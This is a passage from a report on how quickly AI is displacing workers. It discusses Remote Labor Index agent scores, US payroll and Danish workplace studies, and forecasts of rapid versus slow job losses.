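Lawyers also write a lot of text that AI can draft. But a client may not discover a mistake in a contract until a dispute years later, and courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it. Here too, junior lawyers are most at risk, because they do much of the research and first drafting.

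### How quickly is AI reaching clients' quality thresholds?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether AI can do a whole freelance job. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, including product designs, floor plans, animations and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a system that works through many steps on its own, gets the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then compare its result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

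In October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent in the same comparison.

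Better test conditions explain part of the increase to 15.8 percent. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also had a second AI agent criticize each result so that the first could revise it. But clients can provide the same conditions, so the higher scores are still relevant to the job market.

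AI has therefore crossed the quality threshold for a large share of these projects in about a year. The Owens bottle machine took about ten years to go from making heavy beer bottles to making small prescription bottles. If AI keeps improving this quickly, the time needed to improve the technology, one of the main causes of delay in Barnett's cases, will matter much less.

### Why is a high score not the same as adoption?

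A client who tries AI first still has to hire a freelancer when it fails. Trying AI first saves money only if

cost of the AI attempt + checking cost < AI's success rate × freelancer's price.

At a success rate of 2.5 percent, it was worth spending at most $5 on an attempt at the median $200 project, including checking the result. That limit rose to $32 at 15.8 percent and $83 at 41.3 percent. The Center for AI Safety allowed most models to spend up to $50 per project, which would leave $33 for checking at the highest success rate. It allowed Fable 5 up to $150, and an attempt that used it all would lose money on average on the median project, even at that rate. Actual costs may be lower than these spending limits, but the price gap between AI and human work can still be much smaller for whole projects than for a paragraph from a chatbot.

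Clients are more likely to get usable work from AI if they give it only the kinds of work it does well. If it succeeds on 90 percent of simple logos, an attempt on a $200 logo is worth up to $180. The Center for AI Safety found that projects that took people longer were no harder for AI. AI could finish some digital art and coding in minutes but failed to transcribe music. Adoption could therefore be fast in one category while hardly starting in another.

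Checking AI's work is also harder than it looks. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator and the accompanying 3D model was malformed. A client would have noticed only after opening the model in the right program. Clients in mid-2026 could not rely on AI to do the checking either. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI system judge the projects, it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's results, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent.

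The index also leaves out work that requires talking to a client. Its instructions contain everything needed to finish the job, whereas real clients often work out what they want only after seeing a first draft. But the index also omits some work that may suit AI well, such as programming the parts of a website that users don't see.

Far more companies use AI than have replaced anyone with it. According to US Census Bureau figures in Esposito and Zhang, 17 percent of employers used AI in some part of the business in November 2025 and 24 percent in October 2026. An employer counts as a user whether it has automated a department or just uses a chatbot to write emails. Over about the same period, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold.

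### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from the payroll data of ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used this data and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones. The estimate controls for changes that affected a whole company, such as a hiring freeze.

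Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to June 2026. They follow the same companies from January 2021, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three.

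The 16 and 19 percent figures come from different methods, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the gap changed. Under the newer method, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

This is gradual displacement by the definition used here. A fall of 11 percent in 43 months is about 3 percent a year, while losing half in five years requires a fall of 13 percent a year. Even the 19 percent gap grew by about 6 percent a year.

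The losses happened as the cases predict. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young workers in those jobs were no more likely to leave or be dismissed than before. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter in some of the most exposed jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable loss. In California, however, another study cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

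Other work made up for much of the loss. The exposed occupations accounted for about 57 percent of this age group's jobs in 2022, so their decline reduced the group's total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in less exposed occupations reduced the net loss to 1.9 percent. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, and employment grew in every older age group. By contrast, the best estimate for a telephone cutover is that other work fully replaced the lost jobs.

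### Did AI cause the gap?

Some of the evidence points to AI as a cause. The decline in young workers' jobs is concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to the chatbot Claude, and there is no such pattern where they mostly use it to improve their own work. The gap also remains after excluding technology companies or computer occupations, and it kept growing after interest rates peaked.

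The biggest difficulty is separating the effect of AI from that of education. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks to 9 points. The smaller figure is the better guide if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge learned at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

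Employment in exposed jobs had also been falling relative to other jobs since mid-2020. Relative employment had first risen by about 13 points during the pandemic, and by November 2022 it was back at its earlier level. It then fell about another 17 points, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

The decline is much larger at ADP's customers than nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was more than 20 points in both, so the result is believable for those industries. But the 19 percent figure should not be applied to all young Americans. Some of the missing jobs may have moved to new companies, which the payroll sample leaves out.

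### What happened at Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots?

A Danish study can test the effect of AI more directly, because it records which workers and workplaces use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and matched their answers to government records of pay and hours. The survey covers 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, marketing, software development and law. They then compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and similar non-users.

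Two years after ChatGPT's release, users in Denmark had almost the same average pay and hours as they would have had without it. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction, and none of the 11 occupations studied showed a significant effect. The cases predict that marketing and support will lose work before law, but these results show no sign of that order by the end of 2024.

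One reason is that 85 percent of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Another is that most users did not use chatbots heavily. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained their staff, 93 percent of workers had used one for work, but only 28 percent did so every day and 19 percent saved more than an hour a day.

Humlum and Vestergaard also find that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire fewer young people or lose more of them than other workplaces. This is the strongest evidence that something other than AI caused at least part of the decline.

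The comparison doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because a company can lose work to AI without using it. For example, if a marketing agency avoids chatbots but hires fewer beginners because its customers now write their own advertisements with ChatGPT, the comparison counts this as a loss at a workplace that did not adopt AI. The records also end in December 2024, so they cover early chatbots but not the agents that can now finish whole freelance projects.

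### Is there a wider fall in employment?

Unemployment among new graduates should rise if they can't get jobs exposed to AI and don't find other work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for such a rise in the US government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not increase significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

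This can be true even if young people have lost exposed jobs. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, as did a girl who became a waitress after a cutover. The unemployment rate would not show the lower pay. An earlier study, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), found little or no effect on unemployment in exposed occupations and an increase in earnings.

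Job advertisements have changed more. Esposito and Zhang cite figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks online professional profiles. By August 2026, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen behind that in the least exposed by 7 percent for all workers and 20 percent for the youngest, while job postings were 29 percent lower. If hiring falls before headcount, an early stage of displacement should look like this. But a company may also advertise less because it fills more vacancies through referrals, so fewer postings don't necessarily mean fewer hires.

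Comparisons between industries show no clear effect of AI on employment. From the end of 2022 to early 2026, existing workplaces lost 1.1 percentage points more employment in industries that were one standard deviation more exposed to language models, a typical difference between industries. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. New workplaces did not create more jobs in the more exposed industries than in others.

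Esposito and Zhang use these figures to judge how fast AI's gains have arrived. Their model predicts that if the gains arrive all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent, which would have been obvious in the national figures. If the gains are spread over two years, hours fall by 1.1 to 1.9 percent unless existing businesses can expand quickly. If they are spread over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23 percent, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

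These predictions depend on the size of the improvement, which Esposito and Zhang set at a permanent 50 percent rise in what AI can do with a given amount of computing. A larger gain would presumably reduce hours more, even if it arrived gradually. Both work at micro1, an AI company that stands to benefit from the view that AI eventually creates jobs. Their data rule out a large, sudden fall in total employment before April 2026, but a small group such as junior programmers could still have lost jobs quickly.

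### The case for rapid losses

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. His company sells AI, so he may overestimate how much it can do. But losing that many jobs within five years would be what this report calls abrupt displacement, and the past cases give several reasons to take his warning seriously.

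Entry-level jobs can disappear without layoffs if companies don't replace the people who leave, and many leave within two or three years. Companies that already use AI can switch to a better model without new equipment, so many could stop hiring at about the same time.

Competition could push companies to automate more than is good for them. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, displaced workers have less to spend, so every company in the industry loses some sales. Suppose ten companies share a market equally, and automating one worker's task saves $20 but reduces spending in that market by $25. The company that automates saves $20 and loses only $2.50 in sales, so it goes ahead, although the ten companies together lose $5. Every company has this incentive, even if it foresees the result. The example works only if displaced workers find little new income and would have spent much of their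 pay in that industry. A law firm's clerks, for instance, probably buy few legal services.

For Amodei's warning to come true, the decline in the payroll data would have to accelerate sharply, as the decline at Chegg did. In June 2026, 47 months of his five-year period remained. To halve in that time, exposed entry-level jobs would have to fall by about 16 percent a year. So far, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations has fallen by 3 percent a year.

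### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Better models can arrive every few months, but people and organizations change their rules and ways of working much more slowly. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and production around the motors.

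This argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, so a score of 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index does not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that the number of people who have tried AI is a poor guide to how many hours they use it, and the Danish survey found the same. The small rise in software releases fits their view too, since faster coding helped only until people had to do the next step. Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect companies and regulators to keep people in control long after AI performs well in tests.

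The argument for slow diffusion is weakest where adoption requires hardly any reorganization. Upwork's clients could replace a writer with a chatbot in an afternoon, and many seem to have done so. AI may also shorten the later stages of adoption by helping companies connect their systems, rewrite procedures and train staff, which electric motors could not do. Slow diffusion is therefore more believable for hospitals and courts than for small freelance jobs online, with entry-level office jobs somewhere in between.

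### Which observations would favor each forecast?

| Measure | Would favor rapid losses | Would favor slow diffusion | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed US occupations | Falling by at least 13 percent a year | Falling by a few percent a year, or recovering | Falling by about 3 percent a year to June 2026 |
| Experienced workers in the same occupations | Losing jobs too | No change | No comparable gap by June 2026 |
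| Workplaces that adopt AI | Cutting staff faster than others | No difference from others | No difference in Denmark to December 2024 |
| Unemployment of recent US graduates | Well above earlier summers | Close to earlier summers | No significant rise in summer 2026 |
| Finished software | Growing about as fast as coding activity | Growing much more slowly | Releases up 30 percent, coding up as much as 180 percent |

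The latest results are closer to slow diffusion on every line. However, several would look the same early in a rapid loss, because a fall in hiring takes time to reduce the number of workers. The most useful new evidence would be an update of the Danish comparison for 2025 and 2026, which could show whether workplaces that use agents now employ fewer people than similar workplaces that don't. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* follows the payroll data and would show an acceleration sooner, but not whether AI caused it. The payroll figures used here end five months before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't include any response to it.
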